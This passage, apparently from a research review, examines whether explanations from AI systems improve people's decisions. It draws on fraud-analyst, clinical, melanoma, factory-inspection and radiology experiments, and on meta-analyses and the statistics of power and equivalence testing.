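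The analysts noticed the difference between real explanations and random or irrelevant features. They said they were sure of their decision on 24% of payments with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. With random or irrelevant features, their confidence was about the same as with the score alone. They also rated the information on the screen as much worse, although it still included the payment details and the score. These differences in confidence and ratings had no visible effect on how well they decided.

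The study had only three participants, though they were all the fraud analysts the partner organisation had. The researchers also ran the conditions one after another, with SHAP first among the explanations and the two placebos last, so practice could have affected the comparison. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts gradually got better at ignoring explanations, which would make the placebos look quicker than they were. In an interview, one analyst described ignoring explanations that made no sense. However, practice can't explain the confidence ratings, because these dropped at the end of the experiment.

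Neither experiment found a significant gain in accuracy from adding explanations to the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues nevertheless write that the first team had claimed a statistically significant gain from explanations, and they call their own conclusions drastically different. The results differed more on the effect of the score itself, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in 2021 and raised it by almost 6 in 2022.

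### What a realistic fraud rate and real costs change

The fraud rate affects accuracy even if the analysts behave in exactly the same way. If a share π of payments is fraudulent,

accuracy = π × (share of frauds caught) + (1 − π) × (share of legitimate payments accepted)

With π at 0.5, both kinds of payment count equally. If π is set to 0.15, the formula gives the analysts' behaviour from 2021 an accuracy of 77.0% with the details only, 72.1% with the score, and 78.1% to 80.5% with the explanations. The explanation conditions, rather than the details alone, would then have had the highest accuracy, because analysts who saw explanations refused fewer legitimate customers.

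The score would still have come last, so this arithmetic doesn't explain why the score hurt in one experiment and helped in the other. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the unusual amount of fraud confused analysts who expected much less. That is plausible, but the team changed several things at once, and by 2022 the analysts had already taken part in one such experiment.

A realistic fraud rate also makes accuracy a poor measure of success. An analyst who accepted every payment would be right 85% of the time, which is better than the analysts managed in any of the seven conditions. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore calculated the share of possible revenue that the retailer would lose:

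loss = (0.8 × legitimate payments refused + 3 × frauds accepted) ÷ (4 × all legitimate payments)

Each quantity in the formula is a total value in dollars. The 4 stands for the current purchase plus future purchases worth three times as much. The 0.8 combines a 50% chance that a refused customer gives up on this purchase with a 10% chance that the retailer loses the future purchases (0.5 + 0.1 × 3). Accepting a fraudulent purchase costs three times its value, because the retailer loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud.

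If all payments are the same size, an analyst who accepts everything loses 13.2%, or (3 × 15) ÷ (4 × 85), which is a greater loss than in any condition of the experiment. The results for LIME show the same problem, because analysts who saw it had the highest accuracy but also the greatest loss. They refused few good customers but missed many frauds. The differences in loss were not statistically significant, and the weights are estimates that the researchers chose after the experiment, partly by asking the analysts.

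The times in the table include ten minutes for every escalated payment, so fewer escalations account for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved. Analysts took 6 to 16 seconds longer with a real explanation than with the score alone, and the researchers conclude that the explanations reduced the system's value to the business.

The slowdown was statistically significant for SHAP and TreeInterpreter, but it may cost little. If an analyst earns $30 an hour, 16 seconds of her time cost 13 cents. If she reviews payments of $100, the revenue at stake averages $340 per payment by the researchers' formula. An explanation that recovered 0.04% of that revenue would cover the cost of her time, but no experiment with 500 payments per condition could detect such a small gain. However, the estimated loss was higher with all three real explanations than with the score alone, so there is no sign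 of a gain.

### Clinical studies with and without an AI-only condition

Amarasinghe and colleagues also criticise a well-known 2018 study by Lundberg and colleagues. Five anaesthesiologists judged from recordings of operations whether a patient was at risk of hypoxaemia, a shortage of oxygen in the blood. They did better when an AI gave them the risk and the reasons for it. But the study compared this only with doctors working unaided, so it offers no evidence that the reasons helped.

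Warnings about patients can be useful without reasons, so the missing condition is a more serious problem. *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology*, a review that describes Lundberg and colleagues' system, also reports a randomised trial of an early-warning system for low blood pressure. Patients spent a median of 8.0 minutes with low blood pressure when doctors had the system, against 32.7 minutes with standard care.

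Several newer clinical studies include an AI-only condition. In one experiment, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided and 87.7% with the AI's prediction, a significant improvement. When they also saw a map of the pixels that had influenced the prediction, they were right 88.5% of the time, which was not a significant further improvement. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates the experiment as having a low risk of bias.

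Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, studied how explanations affect clinicians' diagnoses when the AI is systematically wrong. They sent written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure to 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be the cause. Each clinician saw some cases with no AI, three with an ordinary model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned some clinicians to also see explanations, which marked areas of the chest X-ray.

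| Change from unaided accuracy (73.0%) | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Jabbour and colleagues conclude that explanations did not reduce the harm from the biased model. The estimated benefit was 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The explanations may therefore have done nothing, or may have undone more than half of the harm, though even then clinicians would have been better off without the biased model.

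The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations for the biased model showed it was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who saw the bones highlighted could have concluded that the model wasn't diagnosing the lungs, but few seem to have done so or to have changed their diagnosis because of it.

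A study can miss this kind of failure if its AI never makes mistakes. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers showed clinicians only correct advice, so an explanation that merely persuaded clinicians to follow the advice would also have raised accuracy.

Who takes part also matters. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, six ophthalmologists looked for early diabetic eye disease unaided, then with the AI's answer and confidence, and then with boxes around the suspicious regions. Three of the six had co-written the paper, so they understood the purpose of the boxes better than an ordinary ophthalmologist would.

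### Melanoma: confidence, trust and accuracy

Two skin cancer studies from one research group can be compared, which is unusual. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), 116 clinicians judged from enlarged photographs whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. The AI explained its diagnoses in dermatologists' terms, for example by naming "grey patterns" and outlining where it found them.

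The clinicians first worked unaided, then saw the AI's diagnosis, and in a third phase judged the same images with the explanation. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles they identified correctly, was 66.2% unaided, 72.3% with the diagnosis and 73.2% with the explanation. The increase after adding the explanation was not statistically significant (p = .34).

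The paper reports that explanations significantly increased clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses, by 12%, and their trust in the AI's decisions, by 18%. The average ratings in the same paper imply smaller increases of 3% to 4%, with confidence rising from about 7.5 to 7.8 on a ten-point scale and trust from about 6.7 to just under 7. The larger percentages are presumably averages of the percentage change on each image, which give a lot of weight to low ratings. For example, a rise from 1 to 2 counts as 100%, while a fall from 2 to 1 counts as only 50%.

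Clinicians also agreed with the AI slightly more often when they saw explanations (79.5% against 77.1%). When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, although that difference could be due to chance. The third phase also introduced the AI's confidence, so these differences may not come from the explanations alone.

A year later the group did find an improvement in accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists judged 16 images each, and explanations raised their balanced accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = .013). Performance improved for 34 dermatologists, got worse for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

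The researchers give several possible reasons for the different result. The new AI was more accurate, and it showed only the explanation it was most confident in, while the old one listed every feature it detected. The dermatologists only had to diagnose, while those in the earlier study also had to rate their confidence and trust.

But all the dermatologists saw the images first without explanations and then again with them. A second look at a difficult lesion could by itself raise scores by a point or two. The researchers reply that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, citing studies of radiology. That makes memory a less likely cause, but it doesn't rule out practice with the task or a change in how carefully people worked. The researchers could have checked for these order effects by having half the dermatologists begin with the explanations.

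Eye tracking in the same study showed that the dermatologists fixed their eyes on more points when they disagreed with the AI than when they agreed, both without explanations (19.6 points against 14.2) and with them (22.7 against 16.7). So readers give an explanation more attention when they already have doubts, as Spillner and colleagues found with students' grades.

An average can hide the split between dermatologists who gained and those who lost. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) examined this kind of variation among ten sonographers, who estimated the age of a fetus from scans in three stages. It is still hard to predict who benefits. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians with more experience of examining enlarged skin images gained slightly more from explanations, but the 2025 study found no link between benefit and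 years of experience.

### Better results with language models

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports clearer evidence in favour of explanations, from an experiment in which radiologists made 2,020 assessments of patient cases with images. Some radiologists worked unaided, while others saw a language model's diagnosis alone, its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a comparison of several possible diagnoses.

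Accuracy with the step-by-step reasoning was 12.2% higher than without AI, 7.2% higher than with the bare diagnosis (p = .040), and 9.7% higher than with the comparison of possible diagnoses. If these are percentage points, the bare diagnosis raised accuracy by about 5 points over no AI and the comparison by only 2.5, so the comparison may have been worse than giving the diagnosis with no explanation.

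The reasoning may have helped because a radiologist can check each step against the image. But a model may reach a different diagnosis when it writes out its reasoning, so the comparison isolates the effect of the explanation only if the diagnosis was the same in both conditions. The advantage over the diagnosis alone had a p-value of .040 and needs to be replicated.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes another study with a favourable result. Clinicians received both correct and incorrect recommendations, and those who saw explanations were better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones than those who saw none. This was a harder test than the one in the strep throat study, because blindly accepting every recommendation would have worsened the clinicians' results.

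### Heatmaps in a factory and on chest X-rays

The strongest case for explanations at work comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), which reports the circuit-board experiment that Truss and colleagues' participants read about. The researchers ran it in 2021 at a Siemens factory in Switzerland with everyone available on one shift. The final sample was 48 people with an average of 13.8 years' experience.

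Each worker inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect, such as a missing component. All workers saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI's quality score from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen half of the workers also saw a heatmap that marked where the AI suspected a defect. Workers had about ten seconds per image, as they might on the job.

A second experiment gave 113 American radiologists 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lung lesion. They too saw a score, with or without a heatmap.

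| | Workers: score only | Workers: score and heatmap | Radiologists: score only | Radiologists: score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Time per image | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | 10.7 s | 10.3 s |

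Both gains in balanced accuracy were statistically significant, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 3 to 12 points for the workers and 1 to 8 for the radiologists. Neither group needed more time. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and assigned each person to a single condition, so nobody carried lessons from one condition into the other.

Persuasion can't fully explain the workers' results, because they became better at both following the AI and overruling it. With the heatmap, 73.1% of them beat the AI's balanced accuracy of 95.6%. But the evidence on overruling is thin because, judging by its scores, the AI was wrong on only five of the 200 boards. The result therefore depends on what those five boards happened to look like.

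The radiologists' results look more like persuasion. With the heatmap, they followed the AI more often when it was right but also overruled it less often when it was wrong. The AI was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays, so agreeing with it more often was bound to improve their accuracy. The heatmap reduced false alarms but didn't help them find more lesions. The averages imply that radiologists wrongly reported a lesion on about 32% of the clear X-rays with the score alone and about 23% with the heatmap.

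Lesions and defects were more common in the experiments than they usually are at work, which again changes what the result is worth. Suppose only one X-ray in 100 shows a lesion and radiologists otherwise behave as they did in the study. Of every 1,000 patients, the heatmap would spare about 93 a false alarm, which may well be worth having, but it would not help radiologists find any of the lesions they now miss.

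Senoner and colleagues didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was. In Lai and Tan's hotel experiment, a sentence stating the AI's accuracy helped at least as much as a heatmap. If the workers had known that the AI was right on almost every board, they might have followed it more readily without a heatmap, and adding one might have helped less. With a heatmap, the average worker and the average radiologist did slightly better than the AI alone, but neither experiment included people working unaided, so neither can show complementary performance.

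### Task, type of error and ease of checking

Expertise doesn't explain why explanations helped in the factory and not in the fraud department. The fraud analysts were experts too, and when Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, the heatmap still raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points.

A more likely reason is that a worker can check a heatmap in seconds. It marks a spot on the board, and the worker compares that spot with a reference picture of a faultless board to see whether the component is missing. A fraud analyst who reads that the time since the last purchase raised the score can confirm the time, but that doesn't settle whether the payment is fraudulent. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they let people verify the answer.

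One could object that the factory heatmap is less an explanation of the score than a second, more detailed answer. The worker learns from the score that something may be wrong, and from the heatmap where to look. A factory manager has no reason to care about this distinction, but it limits what the result can show about bar charts and lists of features, which don't point to anything a person can look at.

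The studies also differ in the cases they used. The factory workers saw every board, including many on which the AI was rightly very confident. The fraud analysts saw only payments on which the model was unsure, so the explanations gave them reasons for an uncertain score. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that this kind of explanation may not suit such cases.

The effect of a heatmap may also depend on the type of error. If the AI raises a false alarm, the heatmap shows the reader which spot to inspect, and she can dismiss the alarm. But if the AI misses a lesion, the heatmap won't necessarily mark it and may draw her eyes elsewhere. The AI in the radiology experiment made both kinds of error, but too few of each to test this idea.

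In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, the AI's errors came from a bias, and the highlighting showed which region the model relied on. To benefit from the highlighting, clinicians had to notice that the region was irrelevant, infer that the model was unreliable for this patient, and then diagnose the case themselves. Each step is harder than seeing that a component is missing. An explanation can therefore be easy to check in principle and still fail to help, because the user must still judge the model's reliability and make the decision.

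*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* tests part of this directly. In it, 56 people with clinical training, from students to senior doctors, judged whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs while an AI gave its recommendation. As the title indicates, explanations they could verify encouraged them to check the evidence in the image. Each condition had only 14 people, and people who look at the evidence may still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

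### From experiments to daily use

Even the studies with professionals mostly simulated real work. The fraud analysts judged old payments, and no patient's treatment depended on the melanoma images. In daily use, decisions have real consequences, and people handle hundreds of cases a day under pressure from a manager to clear the queue.

These pressures could change the effect of an explanation in either direction. One fraud analyst found the experiment much less stressful than live work because there were fewer payments to review in the time available. At least one of the three checked the figures in the explanations, which they might not do on a busy day, so the experiment may have overstated how much explanations slow people down. It may also have understated over-reliance, which the review of human–AI collaboration in healthcare links to time pressure and to explanations that people find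 very reassuring.

Habits take longer to form. At work, the fraud analysts regularly hear from their managers which payments they got wrong. They had no such feedback during the experiment, and with it they might have learned which explanations to take seriously. Their goals also change. The analysts explained that a client may want faster reviews around Black Friday, when an explanation that takes 16 extra seconds may no longer be worthwhile.

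Researchers lose experimental control in a live system, and they often can't learn which decisions were correct. If an analyst accepts a fraudulent payment, the cardholder complains and the retailer finds out, but if she refuses a legitimate one, the customer may simply leave. An explanation that makes analysts more suspicious may therefore lead them to refuse more legitimate payments without researchers being able to count those errors.

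| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds accepted (the retailer finds out) | 90 | 75 |
| Legitimate payments refused (it may never find out) | 90 | 175 |

The retailer would see fraud fall by a sixth and might conclude that the explanation helped. By Amarasinghe and colleagues' weights, with payments of equal size, the 15 extra frauds caught save 45 times the value of a payment, but the 85 extra refusals cost 68 times that value, so the explanation has lost the retailer money. The retailer could discover this by accepting a small random share of the payments that analysts refuse and waiting to see which are fraudulent. That would cost some money. A hospital couldn't withhold treatment at random in the same way, though it can follow patients up.

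Medical reviewers are asking for trials under real conditions. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends prospective studies that compare a prediction alone, a prediction with an explanation, and a prediction with both an explanation and a statement of uncertainty. It also recommends recording when doctors overrule the AI. In anaesthesia, Wang, Song and Wang (2026) report in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* that there is still no standard framework for evaluating explanations.

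Explanations are easier to test in online shops, because shops have many thousands of users and the stakes are low. A shop can randomly choose which customers see a line such as "because you bought a tent" under a recommendation. This controlled evaluation, called an A/B test, removes only the explanation. Suppose each group has 10,000 customers. Without the line, 400 click on the recommendation and 120 buy the product and keep it. With the line, 500 click and 118 buy and keep it.

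The line clearly caused more clicks, but this is not evidence that it increased trust or helped customers find things they want. Some may have clicked out of curiosity, and about the same number as before were happy with what they found.

Clicks on the explanation itself are even harder to interpret. One clinician in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, expected to open the explanation mainly when the AI's risk estimate conflicted with their own impression of the patient. For clinicians like this, a click is a sign of doubt. If the AI got worse, they would disagree with it more often and open more explanations, and a manager who treated clicks as a measure of trust would wrongly report that trust was rising.

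A fall in clicks is just as ambiguous. Clinicians may have stopped opening explanations because they now trust the AI, or because they found that the explanations made no sense, as one of the fraud analysts did. A hospital that wants to know whether its clinicians trust the AI has to ask them.

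## Meta-analyses and surveys of research practice

Most experiments on explanations are too small to settle whether explanations help, so researchers pool their results in a meta-analysis. They convert each result to a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' means divided by their standard deviation. If loan officers get 82% of applications right with a chart and 80% without it, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the result is 0.2. The researchers then average these figures, giving more weight to experiments with less sampling error. Suppose one experiment finds a difference of 0.4 with 50 people per group and another finds 0 with 200 per group. Their sampling variances are about 0.04 and 0.01, so the weights, which are the inverses of the variances, are 25 and 100. The pooled effect is (25 × 0.4 + 100 × 0) ÷ 125 = 0.08. A random-effects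 model allows the true effect to differ between experiments and adds the variance of those true effects to each experiment's sampling variance. If that added variance is 0.03, the weights become 14.3 and 25, and the pooled effect rises to 0.15 because the large experiment's share of the weight falls from 80% to 64%.

### Explanations compared with no help and with AI alone

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles with a random-effects model. Each study put different people in each condition and measured how many decisions they got right.

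| AI with explanations compared with | Participants | Standardised mean difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, these are gains of about 5 points and 1 point. The two rows come from partly different sets of experiments, so subtracting one from the other only roughly shows how much the AI's answer contributed, but it clearly accounted for most of the gain.

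An earlier meta-analysis, by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), reached similar figures with much less data. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* found nine usable articles. The difference in performance was 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) between people who had AI help with explanations and people who had no help, and 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) between people who had AI help with explanations and people who had it without them. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because the two meta-analyses share some articles.

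The two meta-analyses also differ on whether a confidence score counts as an explanation or as part of the baseline. Schemmer and colleagues counted it as an explanation, so they couldn't use Bansal and colleagues' experiments in the comparison with AI alone, since everyone with AI help in those experiments saw the confidence score. That left them with 11 comparisons and 999 people. Haag counted an answer with a confidence score as AI alone, which is a stricter test of an explanation.

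Schemmer and colleagues also report a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new study would probably fall. For explanations compared with AI alone, it runs from −0.59 to 0.74. If true effects follow a normal distribution with the estimated mean and spread, explanations would make people's decisions worse in about 40% of new settings. With so few studies, the spread is very uncertain, and Haag's larger dataset suggests it may be smaller. In that dataset, about half the variation between results was due to something other than sampling error. Removing five unusual estimates out of 68 cut that share to 15% and left the pooled effect almost unchanged, at 0.10.

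Neither analysis helps designers much in choosing an explanation. Haag found that, compared with AI alone, feature attribution had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. Only the effect of feature attribution was statistically significant, but the three did not differ significantly from one another (p = .49), and the interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21. Schemmer and colleagues found that AI with explanations helped much more with texts (0.72) than with tables of data (0.01). However, they compared it with unaided people, so these results are little evidence of what the explanations contributed. Seven of the eight results for tables also come from tasks in which people predicted what criminal defendants would do, so the small effect for tables may be due to that task.

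### Risk of bias

Haag rated each study with a standard checklist for randomised trials, which covers assignment to groups, departures from the planned treatment, missing data, outcome measurement and selective reporting. Seventeen studies had a low risk of bias, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk. Typical problems were that researchers didn't explain how they had assigned people to groups, or that they excluded some participants after assigning them.

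In studies with a low risk of bias, explanations improved on AI alone by 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14), which was not significant. The effect was 0.11 in studies with some concerns about bias and 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45) in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant (p = .06).

Haag concludes that the real benefit is probably even smaller than 0.09. That is the most natural reading, but it rests on only four high-risk studies, which may differ from the others in their tasks or explanations as well as their methods. In the comparison with no help, the effect was instead larger in low-risk studies (0.62) than in studies with some concerns (0.37), though this difference could easily be due to chance. Haag also rated fairly leniently, treating studies as low-risk if their only problem was the lack of a published analysis plan.

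### How many participants a study needs

Researchers usually plan for 80% power at the 5% level. This means that if the effect is real and as large as they assume, the study has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. For two equal groups and a standardised mean difference d, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

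The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

| True effect | People needed per group | Chance that a study with 100 per group finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 (explanations and AI against no help) | 58 | 96% |
| 0.09 (explanations against AI alone) | about 1,940 | 10% |
| 0.05 (the same, low risk of bias) | about 6,280 | 6% |

Bansal and colleagues had about 100 people in each condition, which is large for this field. If the true benefit of explanations is 0.09, nine out of ten studies of that size will find no significant effect. A null result from one such study is therefore almost no evidence against a benefit this small, though it can be good evidence against a large one.

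Studies that find a significant effect will exaggerate it, because with 100 people per group, a difference has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, three times the pooled effect. If explanations gave a small benefit everywhere, we would expect many null results and a few large effects. We would expect roughly the same if explanations gave no benefit and researchers were keener to publish successes. Haag tested for this publication bias by checking whether small studies reported larger effects, and found no sign of it (p = .52).

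The choice of baseline also affects sample-size planning. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, a 2023 review of user studies, counts a sample size as justified if the researchers made any effort before collecting data to recruit enough people. But a researcher could make that effort and still use the wrong effect size. If she used an effect size of 0.52 from studies with unaided groups, she would recruit 58 people per group, and her comparison with AI alone would have about an 8% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09.

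Ignoring carry-over effects, a study that tests each person both with and without the explanation requires far fewer participants. If a person's two scores have a correlation of 0.5, detecting an effect of 0.09 requires about 970 people in total instead of 3,880.

### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

A researcher who wants to claim that an explanation has no useful effect needs an equivalence test. Before collecting data, she chooses the smallest difference that would matter in practice. She then tests two hypotheses, that the explanation helps by at least that much and that it harms by at least that much. If she rejects both at the 5% level, she can claim that the effect is too small to matter. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that difference of zero.

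Suppose a bank decides not to act on changes in accuracy smaller than 2 percentage points, and officers' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. In a trial, accuracy is 0.5 points higher with the chart.

| Officers per group | 90% interval for the gain | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −2.8 to 3.8 points | The chart could still help or harm enough to matter |
| 430 | −0.6 to 1.6 points | Any effect is too small to matter |

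Both trials would show "no significant difference" on an ordinary significance test. The larger one is about the right size to show equivalence. If the chart truly has no effect, a study needs about 17.1 ÷ m² people per group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence, where m is the equivalence limit in standard deviations. That is 428 people per group for a limit of 0.2 and about 1,710 for a limit of 0.1.

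The same reasoning applies to Haag's pooled figures. The effect of 0.09 is significantly above zero, but its whole interval lies below 0.2, so an average benefit can exist and still be too small for many purposes. In the low-risk studies, the interval also lies within 0.2 of zero, but not within 0.1. A bank that cares about a one-point gain can't rule one out from these data.

The researcher has to set the limit in advance, based on the possible gains and losses from the decision. With a generous enough limit, almost any explanation would count as useless.

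### Combinations of people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest meta-analysis of people working with AI before the spread of language models. Its scope is broader than explanations, and it combines 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. For every experiment, the papers reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together.

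On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). The combination did outperform both on average (complementary performance) where people were better than the AI (0.46), but where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance below the AI's own (−0.54).

Explanations made little difference to either comparison.

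| | With explanations (142 effect sizes) | Without explanations (228) |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) |
| Compared with the better of the two | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to pay less attention to explanations and more to the choice of task and the division of work between people and AI. That may be good advice, but the table only weakly supports it. The table mostly compares experiments with explanations to different experiments without them, and these may also differ in task, AI and participants. It is also too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as Haag's 0.09. If the two averages in the first row were independent, the difference between them would be −0.03 with a margin of about 0.17 either way, a range that includes Haag's figure.

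Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since examined whether language models changed these results. In *AutoAnalysis*, they used AI agents to search for experiments with generative AI, read them and extract the results. By October 2026 they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. On average, people working with AI performed 0.53 above people alone and 0.35 below the better of people or AI alone, which is close to the earlier averages.

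This time, experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people alone (p = .002). The finding is exploratory, and the comparison is again with unaided people. Explanations may simply be more common in decision tasks, where the AI alone outperformed people by a wider margin than in creative tasks. The researchers warn that they tested many such factors one at a time and can't separate their effects.

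### Explanations with feedback

People may need to find out whether they were right before they can learn anything from an explanation. A loan officer could notice that the program tends to be wrong when the chart gives most weight to postcodes, but only if she learns how the loans turned out.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis to test the idea. Only ten had conditions that gave participants feedback on the right answers. When people had both explanations and feedback, they and the AI together scored 0.30 above the better of the two alone (95% credible interval −0.18 to 0.48). With explanations but no feedback, they scored 0.31 below it (−0.48 to −0.11). Feedback made no clear difference without explanations.

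The gap of about 0.6 is large, but it comes from comparing different experiments, and only 24 effect sizes had both features. The researchers list ten papers with feedback, and only four of them also tested explanations. In one of the four, by Bansal and colleagues, every group with AI help achieved complementary performance, with or without explanations. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis with each of the original paper's other factors added in turn, and the direction of the results stayed the same, but this is only a partial safeguard with so few papers.

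Bansal and colleagues and Alufaisan and colleagues, two of the four papers, also tested this more directly. Both gave participants feedback, and neither found that explanations significantly improved accuracy over AI alone. So feedback alone is evidently not enough to make an explanation useful, at least within a single short session.

None of the 74 papers varied feedback experimentally. Doing so would require four groups, one for each combination of explanation or no explanation and feedback or no feedback. Each group would need about 785 people (31.4 ÷ 0.2²) to detect a difference of 0.2 between the explanation's effect with feedback and its effect without.

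### How often the baseline is missing

Haag's search found 235 reports that met the first three criteria: a relevant type of explanation, an experiment with people, and a measure of how well those people did a task. Haag excluded 82 of them (35%) because they had no control group. All participants in those studies had explanations, so without an unaided or AI-only condition for comparison, the studies can't show whether explanations improve performance.

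The true share may be higher, because Haag recorded only one reason for each exclusion, and some reports excluded for other reasons may also have lacked a control group. Reports with a control group didn't necessarily have the right one, since a group of unaided people met the criterion.

Research on generative AI has a related gap. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis came with the AI's own score on the task. For the other 91%, nobody can tell whether the person and the AI together did better than the AI alone.

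Many papers on AI explanations include no user study, so they cannot show whether people do better with the explanation than without it. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples that looked sensible. About 22% had a user study, and 23% of those studies, or about 16 papers, involved experts in the relevant field. The share with a user study stayed near 20% over that period, even as more papers added automatic measures.

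Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database, searched the titles and abstracts for signs of testing with people, and read the 253 papers that matched. Of these, 128 included a human evaluation, or 0.7% of all the papers found.

That figure is almost certainly too low. The search looked for "human" or "user" next to words such as "evaluation", "test", "feedback" or "interview", but not "study", so it would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study", the field's usual name for such an experiment. The 18,254 papers also include many that may have had no new explanation to test, such as those that only apply an existing method. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7%. For papers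 that introduce a method at a leading conference, the 22% from Nauta and colleagues is the better estimate because they read the papers rather than matching phrases in the abstracts.

Of the 128 papers Suh and colleagues examined, thirteen didn't say how many people had taken part. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the output explainable, or had them choose between the new explanation and one that was obviously worse, for example because it contained grammatical errors. Almost any explanation would beat such a baseline. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, a 2022 survey of user studies, recommends that researchers report the number of people in each group, how they recruited and paid participants, and exactly what each group saw. A meta-analyst can't use a result without these details.

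### What the averages leave out

The pooled effects cover a narrow range of work. Haag included only decisions that are either right or wrong, and 336 of the 370 effect sizes in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues come from decision tasks. Haag also excluded 19 reports in which people didn't have the explanation during the task, including studies that used explanations for teaching. The pooled effects don't include time, confidence or learning.

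Of those 370 effect sizes, 164 came from studies of crowdworkers. In the newer analysis of generative AI, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did (p < .001), so the averages may understate what motivated staff would gain. That result again concerns AI help as a whole, so it doesn't show that staff would gain more from explanations. All 370 effect sizes came from laboratory or online experiments, and 332 came from single-session experiments.

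The meta-analyses by Haag and by Schemmer and colleagues both excluded studies in which the same people work with and without explanations, because participants might carry something over from one condition to the other. This makes the remaining studies easier to compare, but it rules out some of the best studies with professionals, such as the melanoma experiments, and most research on people who are too few to divide into large groups.

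The age of the AI systems is a bigger problem. The 2024 analysis includes studies only up to June 2023, and its experiments mostly used models that classify images, texts or tables. Haag's analysis is recent, but it covers feature attribution, similar examples and counterfactuals, not the written explanations that most people now get from a language model. The 2026 analysis covers language models but doesn't compare AI with explanations to AI without them. None of these meta-analyses isolates the effect of a modern model's written explanation, and individual experiments on such explanations have had conflicting results.

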